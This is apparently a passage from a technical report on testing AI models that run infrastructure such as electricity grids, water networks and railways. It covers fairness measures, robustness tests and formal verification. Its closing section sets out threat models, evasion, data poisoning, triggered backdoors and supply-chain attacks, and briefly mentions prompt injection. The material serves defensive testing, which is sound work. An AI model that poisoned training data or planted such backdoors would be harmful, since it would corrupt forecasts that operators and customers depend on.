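The absolute error shows how large the forecast errors are, and the signed error shows whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low. If the rural substations have an absolute error of 9% and a signed error of −8%, the forecasts are nearly always too low, and a simple correction might remove much of the error. If the signed error is close to zero, the high and low errors roughly cancel out. Testers should still check the seasons separately, because forecasts that are 9% too low in winter and 9% too high in summer also average to zero.

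*Fairness-enhancing deep learning for ride-hailing demand prediction* (2023) measures fairness as the gap in mean percentage error between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. It also reports that earlier travel-demand models tended to underestimate demand in low-demand areas.

The way testers average errors can hide a group that the model forecasts poorly. Suppose each rural substation draws 5 megawatts and each of the others draws 20. If the distributor weights errors by demand, the overall error falls from 3% to about 2.5%, although no forecast has improved.

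A warning system needs different measures:

- Miss rate = missed events ÷ all real events
- False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ all cases without an event
- Calibration gap = average predicted probability − share of cases in which the event happened

Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the rates at which events occur. Suppose a model gives each of 100 old pumps and 100 new pumps a 20% chance of failure, and 35 old pumps and 5 new ones fail. The model looks perfectly calibrated across all 200 pumps, because 40 failures is 20%, but it badly understated the risk for the old pumps.

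The next step is to work out how much of a difference could be due to chance. Suppose the distributor's overload warning misses 3 of 10 overloads at rural substations and 10 of 100 elsewhere. The miss rates are 30% and 10%, but the 95% confidence intervals, roughly the ranges of true rates that fit the data, are 11% to 60% and 6% to 17%. The rural rate could be six times the rate elsewhere or about the same. The distributor needs more rural overloads, real or simulated, to tell which.

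Large samples can make results look more certain than they are. Forty substations produce 14,600 daily forecasts a year, but these forecasts are not independent, because one cold spell affects all the substations. Testers can allow for this with a bootstrap, in which a computer repeatedly draws whole substations or whole weeks at random from the data and recalculates the gap between groups each time. The spread of the results indicates the uncertainty. Making many comparisons can also produce false discoveries. A tester who compares 20 pairs of groups at the usual 5% significance level will find about one "significant" difference, on average, even if the model has no bias.

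*Error Parity Fairness* (2022) presents hypothesis tests for whether forecast errors differ between groups. Applying them to US COVID-19 projections revealed disparities linked to race and ethnicity. The tests detect unfairness but may not measure its size, so an operator should report the gap in percentage points or megawatts alongside any significance test.

Finally, testers look for the cause, because the remedy depends on it. If they suspect thin meter coverage, they can remove urban meters from the training data until coverage matches the rural level, retrain the model and see whether the urban error rises towards 9%. If the error hardly changes, buying more meters would waste money, and testers should look for another cause, perhaps the distance to the nearest weather station.

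### What studies of infrastructure have found

The clearest example of unequal detection comes from Strotherm and Hammer's *Fairness-Enhancing Ensemble Classification in Water Distribution Networks* (2024). They simulated leaks of three sizes at every point of a 32-node water network with three pressure sensors. Their detector predicted the pressure at each sensor from the readings of the others, and raised an alarm when the real pressure differed too much from the prediction. They divided the network into three zones and compared how often the detector found leaks in each. For leaks 15 centimetres across, it found 100% in the best-served zone and 64% in the worst-served.

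The ratio of the two rates is 0.64, and Strotherm and Hammer regard 0.8 or more as desirable. They reached about 0.8 by adjusting the alarm thresholds, which lowered overall accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. They could also reach a perfect ratio of 1, but accuracy then fell to 50%, the worst possible. A ratio alone is therefore a poor target. An operator could raise it from 0.64 to 0.8 by finding fewer leaks in the best zone, without finding any more in the worst. A minimum detection rate for every zone makes more sense. The network is small and simulated, and there is no information about who lives in each zone, so the result shows that detection is uneven but not that any social group suffers from it.

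Real meter data give a less clear picture. *An Empirical Benchmark of Deep Time-Series Models for Smart Meter Energy Forecasting* (Kavoosighafi, Eidenskog and colleagues, 2026) compared nine deep-learning forecasters on data from 5,561 London households and 73 American ones. In London, the choice of model made little difference in three of the four neighbourhood types. In the fourth, labelled "Challenged" in the data, the best model had a mean squared error of 0.134 and the worst 0.192. But this group contained only seven households, and the standard error of each model's figure was at least 0.069, more than the gap between the best and worst models. Kavoosighafi and colleagues rightly decline to rank the models on this group.

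In the American data, the squared error was about 1.3 for town homes, 0.5 for single-family homes and 0.3 for apartments. The researchers attributed the differences to how much electricity each type of home uses. Electricity use cannot fully explain them, since single-family homes used the most but did not have the largest errors. With only about 15 town homes in the data, a few unusual households could account for much of the difference. A percentage error would have made the groups easier to compare.

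A single accuracy figure is not enough to test a model for bias. *Census Tract-Level Power Outage Prediction and Sensitivity Analysis During Extreme Events* (2026) describes a model that predicts outages in small areas from weather, social and infrastructure data. Tested on each of four major storms in turn, it classified 75.5% of cases correctly. Areas with higher social vulnerability had a higher probability of an outage. An operator using such a model to send repair crews would also need to know the share of outages it misses in those areas, because its accuracy there could be much lower than the 75.5% average.

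For visual inspection, such as sorting photographs of railway track, the groups come from how people took and labelled the pictures. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025), in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, list image selection, framing, lighting and labelling as sources of bias. They suggest testing a model on images from a different collection, and using maps that highlight which parts of a picture influenced the result. A railway could test a crack detector on photographs from another line and, if it does badly there, the maps might show that it reacts to the colour of the ballast instead of the crack.

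### Why fairness measures conflict

When the base rate, the share of cases in which the event really happens, differs between groups, an operator usually has to choose between measures because it cannot make all of them equal for every group. Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, published proofs of this in the 2010s.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 old pumps and 50 of 1,000 new pumps will fail this year. For both groups, a warning system catches 80% of the failures, and half of its warnings are correct.

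| | Old pumps | New pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps that will fail | 200 | 50 |
| Failures caught | 160 | 40 |
| False alarms | 160 | 40 |
| Sound pumps | 800 | 950 |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 4.2% |

The miss rate and the reliability of a warning are equal, so the false-alarm rates cannot be. Chouldechova's general formula makes the connection explicit. If p is the base rate, m the miss rate and v the share of warnings that are correct, then:

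False-alarm rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

If two groups have the same v and m but different p, their false-alarm rates differ, unless the system never raises a false alarm or catches no failures. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for probability scores. Unless the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a score that is calibrated in each group cannot also have the same average for failing pumps in both groups and the same average for sound pumps in both groups.

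Fairness testing is still useful despite this result, but the operator has to choose a measure and defend the choice. The consequences of each type of error are the best guide. If a missed failure cuts off water and a false alarm takes an hour to inspect, equal and low miss rates should take priority. The false-alarm rate matters far more when each false alarm sends an investigator to a customer's door to look for theft.

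Demographic parity, a common measure of bias, requires the same share of positive results in every group, which makes it a poor fit for most fault detection. For the pumps, it would require warnings for equal shares of old and new ones, although old ones fail four times as often. Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal (2022), in *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, accept that the measure is inappropriate when groups differ for legitimate reasons.

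### Standards and ratings

ISO/IEC TR 24027 lists measures for comparing a system's performance across groups. Among them, equality of opportunity compares how often the system catches real events, predictive equality compares false-alarm rates, and equalised odds compares both. All three suit yes-or-no outputs such as leak alarms, so testing a demand forecaster also requires comparing signed and absolute errors.

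The follow-up specification, TS 12791, turns the subject into tasks. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) covers both categories and numerical predictions. Its final draft requires organisations to set quantitative limits before testing, to justify them, and to explain any difference in correctness between groups to the people concerned. Testing has three parts:

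- Static tests examine the data without running the model. Testers check, for example, whether missing or corrupted records fall more heavily on one group.
- Model tests compare how correct the outputs are for each group, using data kept apart from the training set and including extreme inputs.
- System tests cover the processing around the model and the way people use it, since staff can add bias by relying on some outputs too readily.

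Developers often leave sensitive information out of a model and then cannot test for its effects. ISO/IEC's draft specification allows them to keep that information as separate data for testing. The distributor could attach local income statistics to each substation for the bias test without giving them to the forecaster. For labels, the draft suggests adding cases with known answers and comparing several people's labels for the same item. It also warns against assuming that human labels are good.

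The specification lets each organisation set its own pass mark. This is sensible, since no single limit could suit both a leak detector and a demand forecaster, but it means that two operators can follow the specification and accept very different gaps. Another standard, from IEEE (2025), includes fairness measures and test procedures, and StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* describes a draft European standard written with the EU's AI Act in mind.

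India has gone further by drafting a fairness standard that produces a score. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC), part of the telecoms ministry, issued the draft on 29 December 2022, according to the industry association nasscom (2023). Communications Today reports that TEC planned to make the assessment voluntary. Assessors rate the risk of bias with a questionnaire, choose measures and thresholds, and then run the tests. Agarwal and colleagues, two of whom work at TEC, write that the standard mainly covers data in tables and models trained on labelled examples. Their telecoms examples include a network that allocates capacity unfairly by geography, device type or equipment make.

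The score has two formulas, which Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal proposed. For each attribute, such as region, the Bias Index measures how far n fairness measures are from their ideal values, which are 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio. The Fairness Score combines the indexes for m attributes:

- Bias Index = √[Σ (measured value − ideal value)² ÷ n]
- Fairness Score = 1 − √[Σ (Bias Index)² ÷ m]

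A Fairness Score of 1 is perfect, but this single number can also hide poor results for one group. If an operator tests four attributes and finds a Bias Index of 0.4 for region and zero for the rest, the Fairness Score is 0.8. It is also 0.8 if all four indexes are 0.2. Operators should publish the separate indexes, and preferably the error rates behind them.

*Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) presents the first open-source tool for the standard. The researchers tested it on criminal-justice data, which have little relevance to telecoms. They also replaced the ideal values in the Bias Index with the results of a baseline model that they had trained to be fair. They report a gap between groups in favourable outcomes of 0.187 for this baseline and 0.106 for a model they had built to show racial bias. Because the baseline was further from equality, comparison with it would penalise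 a fairer model. Assessors should keep to the fixed ideal values in the original formula.

### Is fairness relevant to a machine that watches pumps?

Some models that assess equipment rather than people do not need to be tested for fairness. If two pumps share the work at one station, for example, an error about either pump affects customers equally, so testers need to study only technical error. Collecting data about customers for a fairness test also costs money and raises privacy problems.

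Where each pump serves its own district, a technical bias in a model can produce unequal service. If the model misses more failures among old pumps, and the old pumps are mostly in poorer districts, those districts get worse service. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) finds that vulnerable communities often have ageing infrastructure, more frequent outages and slower restoration, which makes this pattern plausible. Most of this evidence concerns power cuts in general and does not show that AI made them worse. There is still good reason to test for this bias, because a model trained on records of unequal service may help to continue the inequality.

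The distributor can decide which tests a model needs by tracing the effects of its errors. A low forecast can lead to a badly timed repair, so rural customers might lose power more often than others. The forecasting model therefore needs both kinds of test. A model that only ranks maintenance reports from a single site for engineers to read probably needs just the technical one.

Even then, the test results do not determine what would be fair. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026) distinguishes horizontal fairness, which means aiming for comparable service everywhere, from vertical fairness, which means giving more weight to communities that an outage would hurt most. A plan that restores every area within six hours satisfies horizontal fairness but may fail vertical fairness if many people in one area depend on electrical medical equipment. Data scientists can show the trade-offs of each choice,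 but the senior manager who is accountable for the service has to decide, within the limits set by the regulator.

### The US dispute over fairness language

The language of fairness has become a political issue in the United States. Many organisations use the 2023 risk framework from the standards institute NIST as a reference. It lists fairness, with harmful bias managed, among the traits of trustworthy AI, according to AGORA's summary, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*. In July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

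A similar change has already happened elsewhere at NIST. Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025) reports that the word "equity" appeared about 30 times in the first two drafts of those guidelines but not in the final version. It was not in the 2017 edition either. Brown (2026), in *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front*, reports a broader warning from civil-rights advocates that new federal policies could make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI.

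As of August 2026, NIST was revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), according to the framework's web page. The instruction, as NIST summarises it there, does not mention bias as such, so the passages on harmful bias could survive in some form.

Operators can compare errors by make of pump, season or substation without using any of the disputed words, and they have no engineering reason to stop. Comparisons between communities are more likely to be dropped, because an operator that takes its list of tests from NIST may drop them if the framework no longer includes them. The distributor can avoid depending on the framework's wording by setting limits on differences between groups in its own acceptance criteria. For example, it might require that the average error at rural substations be no more than two percentage points above the average at other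 substations. The hypothetical forecaster, with a gap of 6.67 points, would fail.

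## How is robustness to faults and changed conditions measured?

The gap between rural and other substations shows how the forecaster performs under the conditions in its test data. To measure robustness, testers deliberately change those conditions and measure how much the error rises. They mostly study changes that occur without malicious intent, such as noisy sensors, missing or frozen readings, replaced equipment, extreme weather and new patterns of demand. Attacks require different tests because an attacker can search for the most damaging change available.

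### What a robustness claim has to say

The claim that "the forecaster is robust" is too vague to test. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, write that a claim must name the system, the behaviour expected of it, the condition and the acceptance criterion. If the condition can vary in degree, the claim must also state the degree. Their example is an image classifier that must maintain a minimum accuracy under a stated level of random noise.

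A usable claim for the hypothetical forecaster would be that "when 5% of meters, chosen at random, stop reporting, version 4 keeps its average error across all 400 substations at or below 3.5%." The words "chosen at random" matter because losing every meter in one district is a different fault. Passing this test would not show that the forecaster stays accurate with frozen meters, because evidence about one kind of change does not carry over to another.

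Owotogbe and colleagues drew 43 requirements for robustness audits from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were favourable. This is weak support, because few people would disagree that auditors should check data for errors, for instance, and nobody has yet tried the full set in real audits. The practitioners' comments led to a useful 44th requirement, that auditors should identify the outside models, data and services a system depends on and say how limited access to them restricts the conclusion. For example, the distributor buys its weather forecasts. If the supplier won't say how often its stations fail, the distributor can test how the forecaster responds to bad temperatures but can't determine how often it will receive them.

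### Perturbation tests and severity curves

In a perturbation test, the tester takes records with known outcomes, alters the inputs and runs the model again. Everything else stays the same, so any extra error comes from the alteration.

| Change | How a tester can imitate it | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Add random errors to the readings | The size of the errors and how long each one lasts |
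| Missing readings | Delete the readings of some meters | The share of meters, and whether they are scattered or in one district |
| Frozen readings | Repeat a meter's last value | The number of hours |
| Replaced equipment | Shift or rescale one sensor's readings from a given date | The size of the shift |
| New demand | Add the estimated load of new heat pumps to past demand | The number of heat pumps |

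In the last of these tests, the tester also has to change the recorded outcome, because the heat pumps would have raised real demand. Frozen readings can do more harm than missing ones, because software usually has a routine for filling gaps, but a frozen meter still supplies a number that looks valid.

Repeating the test with larger and larger changes gives a severity curve, which plots error against the size of the change. The curve shows where performance becomes unacceptable and whether it declines gradually or suddenly. Chen, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting*, drew such curves for six models that forecast solar power over the next 24 hours. They simulated solar plants at 100 sites in five US climate zones and added progressively larger errors to the sunlight forecasts that the models used.

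LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, was the most accurate when weather forecasts were perfect. Its error, as a fraction of average output, was below 0.03 in four of the five zones. When the typical error in forecast sunlight reached about 30% of the clear-sky level, LightGBM's average error was about 0.27. Error rose much more slowly for GRU and PatchTST, two neural networks that read the data as a sequence. In one zone, PatchTST overtook LightGBM when the sunlight error was only about 6%. An operator that compared the models on perfect weather forecasts would have chosen LightGBM, which loses its lead in realistic conditions.

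A railway can test an inspection model the same way, by darkening its test photographs step by step and plotting the share of cracks that the model misses. It should stop darkening a photograph when a person can no longer see the crack, because the label "crack" no longer describes what the picture shows. Darkening a photograph does not reproduce glare or the shadow of a rail, so the railway should also photograph some of the same track at different times of day.

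AI that controls equipment needs a longer test because a wrong action, such as discharging a battery too early, changes every situation that follows. Testers therefore have to rerun the whole simulated day and measure the final consequences, such as the energy customers did not receive.

### Are artificial faults like real ones?

A common objection to perturbation tests is that testers choose changes that are easy to program. Random noise that differs from hour to hour tends to average out, whereas a real fault may last for days and affect many sensors at once. A model could therefore pass a test that uses random noise but fail when a communications mast goes down.

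Testers can answer much of this objection by basing the pattern of the changes on records. Chen and colleagues compared past forecasts from a US weather model with what happened. The real errors were larger under cloud and tended to persist, with a correlation of about 0.5 between one hour and the next, so they gave their artificial errors the same features. When errors persisted, the neural networks overtook LightGBM only at larger error sizes, and in one zone two of the simpler networks never did. Independent noise would have made the networks look better than they were. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully reproduce how errors at different sites are related, which matters to a distributor because a single weather front can spoil the forecasts for hundreds of substations.

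The pattern of a fault can matter more than its size. Suppose the hypothetical distributor deletes 10% of its meters at random, and the average error rises from 3% to 4.1%, with about the same increase everywhere. It then deletes the same number of meters, but this time takes all of those at 40 neighbouring substations. The average is again 4.1%, but the error is 14% at those 40 substations and still 3% at the other 360. Both averages are below the 5% at which the distributor returns to its old method, but the second fault breaks the separate limit of 8% at any one substation. The distributor's communications log would show which pattern is more common.

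Fault records contain only the faults that somebody noticed, so a meter that froze for six hours may not appear, and new equipment has no fault history. Testers can use recorded faults to estimate performance in ordinary service, and artificial faults to see what happens when a fault is worse than any on record.

### Replaying extreme weather

To test how a model handles severe weather, operators can often use a real event. The tester keeps the records of a past heatwave or storm out of the training data and then runs the model on them as if those days were happening now.

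*R²Energy* (Sheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 forecasting models on records from 902 wind and solar stations in four Chinese provinces. It used official Chinese criteria to label heatwaves and rainstorms. The table gives some of the results for day-ahead forecasts in Anhui province, as average error divided by the station's capacity. Autoformer is a more complex neural network than GRU.

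| Model and source | Normal weather | Heatwave | Rainstorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, wind | 0.107 | 0.095 | 0.160 |
| Autoformer, wind | 0.215 | 0.165 | 0.486 |
| GRU, solar | 0.087 | 0.068 | 0.068 |

Rainstorms raised GRU's error on wind data by half and more than doubled Autoformer's. Autoformer's storm result varied widely over five training runs, so the exact figure is unreliable, but it was the worst of the 16 models. An overall average would hide most of these increases, because rainstorms make up only 0.4% of the Anhui wind records.

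The solar figures show that extreme weather does not always make forecasting harder. Heatwaves usually bring clear skies, which are easy to predict. The low error in rainstorms is misleading because solar panels produce little power under thick cloud, which leaves less room for error. GRU's error was 31% lower than that of a simple physical formula in normal weather, but only 1% lower in rainstorms. Testers should therefore report both a model's error and how it compares with a simple alternative in the same conditions.

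The benchmark covers changes in weather but not faulty equipment. Sheng and colleagues gave the models a reconstruction of the actual weather instead of a forecast, which removes the errors that forecasters make in storms. They also discarded every stretch of data with a missing or suspect reading, including periods when a station's output stayed identical for more than 24 hours. The 24-hour rule catches frozen sensors, but it could also remove a calm day when a wind farm really stood still.

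Studies of electricity demand forecasting disagree about how much extreme weather increases errors. In *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026), one neural network had an average error of 2.2% on the Texas grid overall and 4.3% during extreme events. *Reliable Grid Forecasting* (2026) reports that errors in California were only 3.4% larger than average in hours above 30°C, which would raise an error of 3% to 3.1%. Different definitions of "extreme" may explain much of the difference, because the Texas researchers used a statistical filter that picks out unusual values, while many hours above 30°C in California belong to ordinary summer days. An operator should state its definition before testing and report results for the most severe conditions separately.

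The hypothetical distributor has one suitable event on record, a six-day heatwave that reached 38°C. It replays those days using the weather forecasts issued at the time, then does so again with 10% of the meters removed at random. It runs the old method on the same data.

| Condition | Forecaster's error | Old method's error | Is the forecaster within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal days | 3.0% | 5.0% | Yes |
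| 5% of meters missing | 3.3% | 5.1% | Yes |
| 10% of meters missing | 4.1% | 5.3% | Yes |
| 20% of meters missing | 6.4% | 5.9% | No |
| Heatwave | 7.2% | 6.1% | No |
| Heatwave with 10% of meters missing | 9.5% | 6.6% | No |

With 5% of the meters missing, the forecaster meets the distributor's 3.5% acceptance limit, which supports the planned range of at least 95% of meters reporting. With 10% missing, it doesn't meet the limit but is still more accurate than the old method. Under its written rule, the distributor would still switch the forecaster off, because this is outside the validated range. The distributor could add a looser limit for such days if the independent reviewer agrees and checks it on fresh data.

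In the heatwave, the forecaster's error exceeds the 5% limit, so the distributor should use the old method. The old method's error also exceeds 5%, so the control room needs more spare capacity than usual. At a substation drawing 20 megawatts, that error would be about 1.2 megawatts instead of the usual 1.

The two faults together raise the error by 6.5 percentage points, more than the 5.3 points they add separately. Chen and colleagues' results suggest why this can happen. When they made the weather forecasts very noisy, the share of a prediction that depended on those forecasts fell by a median of 39 percentage points, and the share that depended on past power output rose by 13. A storm that makes the weather forecast inaccurate and cuts off the meters would damage both sources of information.

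The replay produces 2,400 forecasts, but they all come from one heatwave, and an operator may need to test on more. Customers may also have bought air conditioners since then, in which case the test will underestimate the error in the next heatwave.

### Covering the validated range

Historical records leave gaps, which testers can find by dividing the planned range into cells. The distributor wants to validate the system at temperatures from −5°C to 30°C, which makes seven bands of five degrees. Adding two bands for the share of meters reporting and three for the age of the weather forecast gives 7 × 2 × 3 = 42 cells. If its test year includes at least ten days in 33 of these cells, coverage is 79%, and the distributor must collect more data for the other nine, simulate them or remove them from the range.

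Five conditions with four levels each give 1,024 combinations, too many to test if each simulation takes hours. A well-chosen set of 16 scenarios can include every pair of levels from different conditions, such as high temperature with an old weather forecast. It will miss most failures that need three conditions at once, so engineers should add any dangerous combinations they already know about.

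High coverage shows only that the tester has tried the conditions. The model may have failed in some of them, and a simulated scenario may be inaccurate. To simulate a 40°C day, for example, the distributor must assume how much electricity customers would use. If it assumes that demand keeps rising by 2% per degree, the test measures how closely the forecasts match that assumption.

Test data also need not match the mix of conditions in normal operation. Adelard notes that they should represent the items of concern, so their profile may differ from that of the training data. The distributor can include far more hot days than a normal year contains, as long as it reports the results for those days separately.

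### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

No test covers everything, so operators also need to know when a system is operating in new conditions. The simplest detector compares each input with the lowest and highest values in the training data. It would flag a temperature of 38°C if the training data contained nothing that high, but it would miss an unusual combination of values that are each within range.

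A better detector measures how far a combination lies from the usual pattern. Take two neighbouring weather stations whose temperatures have a correlation r of 0.9. Let a and b be their readings, each expressed as the number of standard deviations from its average. A standard measure, the Mahalanobis distance D, is then:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

If both stations are two standard deviations warmer than average, D is about 2, which is unremarkable. If one is two standard deviations warmer and the other two colder, D is about 9. Each reading is plausible alone, but together they suggest that a sensor has failed.

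The operator has to choose the threshold distance at which the detector raises an alarm. If 1% of normal days trigger an alarm, staff will see about four false alarms a year. Testers should then measure how many unusual days and injected faults the detector catches, excluding any examples used to set the threshold.

A model can also signal unfamiliar conditions by forecasting a range that widens when it is less certain, instead of a single number. *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) tested this on Texas electricity demand. During heatwaves, ranges meant to contain the true demand 90% of the time did so 89.6% of the time for the paper's own model and 85.1% for a group of five networks. An ordinary network with a fixed margin of 2 gigawatts either way captured the true demand about 65% of the time, and at one point in a heatwave its forecast was off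 by 5 gigawatts. Testers should also report the width of the ranges, since ranges could contain every outcome but be too wide to be useful.

Detectors that monitor only inputs miss changes in how those inputs relate to the outcome being predicted. If thousands of customers install heat pumps, demand at 2°C rises even though that temperature is still within the usual range. Staff can discover this only by comparing forecasts with actual demand once the system is in service.

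### Formal verification

A test checks one input at a time, whereas formal verification can prove that a network behaves acceptably for every input in a region, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. For a forecaster f and a normal input x₀, a typical property is:

For every input x in the region, |f(x) − f(x₀)| ≤ the permitted change

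A tester can try to prove that a network is robust across a region of inputs, such as every temperature within one degree of the reading. Interval bounds are a simple way to attempt this proof. The tester passes the lowest and highest possible values through each step of the network instead of a single number.

Take a tiny hypothetical network that forecasts a substation's demand in megawatts from x, the number of degrees above 25°C. It has two internal units:

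- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, x − 2)
- Forecast = 20 + h₁ − h₂

At 27°C, x is 2 and the forecast is 22 megawatts. Suppose the thermometer may be wrong by one degree, so x lies between 1 and 3, and the distributor allows the forecast to move by at most 1 megawatt. The forecast must then stay between 21 and 23. The bounds follow step by step:

1. h₁ lies between 1 and 3.
2. x − 2 lies between −1 and 1, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
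3. The lowest possible forecast is 20 + 1 − 1 = 20, and the highest is 20 + 3 − 0 = 23.

The lower bound of 20 is outside the limit, so the proof fails. But the network can never produce 20, because that would require h₁ and h₂ to both equal 1, and h₁ equals 1 only when x is 1, while h₂ equals 1 only when x is 3. The tester can tighten the bounds by splitting the region in two. For x between 1 and 2, h₂ is always 0 and the forecast lies between 21 and 22. For x between 2 and 3, h₁ lies between 2 and 3 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so the forecast lies between 21 and 23. Both ranges are within the limit, which proves the property for the whole region.

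Leading tools combine tighter bounds with this kind of splitting. Exact methods find the true worst case but scale poorly, according to *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025). Interval bounds are fast enough for some grid calculations as well as for neural networks. *Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) applies them to scheduling power flows that remain safe if a piece of equipment fails.

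An annual competition gives the best indication of how large a network the tools can handle. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The time limit averaged under two and a half minutes per case.

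The smallest networks had only about 100 parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training, and the largest had 138 million. The largest accounted for only 18 cases, and the winner left 209 cases unsettled overall, so its overall score does not show that it can handle a network of that size. Image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters accounted for 400 cases, so the winner must have settled at least 191 of them, even if all 209 unsettled cases were in this group. Difficulty also depends on how the network was trained and how large a region the tester chooses. On one image network trained to be robust, the same tool could not settle 14% of 10,000 cases in 1,000 seconds each.

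Many models for infrastructure are small enough to verify formally. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes networks of 4,000 to 680,000 parameters that predict how to run a power system. The tools check whether the predictions still respect limits on line loading, generator output and voltage when demand changes. Another set of networks estimates the remaining life of aircraft components and is checked with 2 to 16 inputs altered by 5% to 40%. Time-series foundation models, which developers train on large collections of data from many fields, can have hundreds of millions of parameters, so operators will mostly have to rely on perturbation tests and replay for these. Operators should also ask the vendor whether the training data already contains the event they plan to replay.

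A network can be proven stable and still be useless. For example, one that forecasts 22 megawatts in all conditions would pass the stability test above. The tools that find proofs can also be wrong. The one that came fourth in 2026 gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, so an operator that relies on a proof should confirm it with a second tool.

### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks for

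Part 1 of the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, a technical report from 2021, sorts methods for assessing robustness into statistical, formal and empirical. Statistical methods measure performance on test data, as a severity curve does, while empirical methods rely on trials and expert judgement. The report describes a process in which testers state a robustness goal, plan and run the tests, and decide whether the results meet the goal.

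Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods and describes four properties that testers can check. Stability means that the output stays the same, or within a set margin, throughout a given region of inputs. Sensitivity is how much the output varies as the inputs change. Relevance concerns which inputs influence the result, such as whether it depends on the crack or the ballast in a photograph of track. Reachability is whether any permitted sequence of inputs could lead a system that acts repeatedly, such as a battery controller, into an unsafe state.

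The series does not set pass marks, so an operator can follow it and still choose a region so small that almost any network would pass. For example, the operator could allow for a thermometer error of 0.1°C when its own maintenance records show errors of 1°C.

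## How are models tested against deliberate attack?

Tests for ordinary faults do not cover an attacker, who can choose the most damaging error. Testers therefore search for that error themselves, within limits they define beforehand in a threat model.

### The threat model

A threat model covers the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI (AI 100-2), divides goals into three groups: making the system unusable, making it give wrong answers, and extracting private information such as the training data or the model itself. Model theft matters to operators partly because the thief can rehearse other attacks on the copy.

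The taxonomy also classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its workings but may be able to send it inputs and see the answers. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Attackers also differ in their access, meaning what they can change, such as live inputs, training data, program code or the model's parameters.

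The hypothetical distributor might write its threat model like this: "The intruder wants the forecast for one substation to be too low on a cold evening. The intruder knows which 20 weather stations the forecaster uses and has seen past forecasts, but does not have the model. The intruder can change the temperatures from any three stations by up to 2°C but cannot alter the meters." Security staff should be able to justify each limit. For example, the limit of three stations makes no sense if all 20 send their data through one unprotected link.

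Most tests of this kind assume that the attacker has already broken in. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026), which examines fast substitutes for nuclear cooling simulations, explicitly assumes that an attacker can already corrupt the sensor readings. A bad result therefore shows how much damage an intruder could do, and security staff have to estimate separately how likely an attacker is to gain that access.

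Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, point out that research often assumes testers can work offline and inspect the model. Operators, however, have to keep the service running and often depend on vendors' models that they cannot inspect. A distributor that wants to run white-box tests on a purchased forecasting model should secure the right to do so in the contract.

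### The main kinds of attack

The table applies four attacks from the NIST taxonomy to the hypothetical forecaster.

| Attack | What the intruder changes | Example | What testers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The inputs to a finished model | False temperatures reach the forecaster on a cold evening | Search for the most harmful change the threat model allows |
| Poisoning | The training data or the model's parameters | Someone alters old meter readings before staff retrain the model | Train copies on altered data and measure how much worse they perform |
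| Backdoor | The training data or code, and later an input that contains a trigger | Forecasts are normal except when three stations report a certain combination of temperatures | Look for odd training records; compare the model with one trained separately |
| Supply-chain compromise | A model, software library or update before it reaches the operator | A vendor's update contains an altered model | Check the origin of each file; repeat the acceptance tests after each update |

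Poisoning that damages a model everywhere is comparatively easy to notice because the model's overall accuracy falls. Targeted poisoning affects only a few cases and can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. Vassilev and colleagues note that operators of industrial systems often retrain attack detectors on recent operating data to keep up with drift, so an intruder can feed in false signals during retraining and teach the detector to accept them.

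The damage from simple poisoning is easy to estimate. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) describes tests in which researchers raise a random share of past electricity loads by a set percentage. If someone raised 10% of the distributor's records by 20%, the average recorded load would rise by 2%, and a simple model trained on those records would forecast about 2% too high. To detect this error, testers would need meter records from outside the altered archive.

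Backdoors are much harder to find by ordinary testing. The distributor produces 146,000 substation forecasts a year (400 × 365). If normal conditions match a backdoor's trigger once in a million forecasts, a year of test data has about a 14% chance of including the trigger. Some tools try to reconstruct the trigger from the model, but Vassilev and colleagues report that most defences were designed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger pattern. Controlling the training data and the model file is likely to protect a forecasting model better than searching for triggers. A bill of materials helps by recording where each component came from.

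Language models face a further attack, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text that the model reads.

### Choosing test cases

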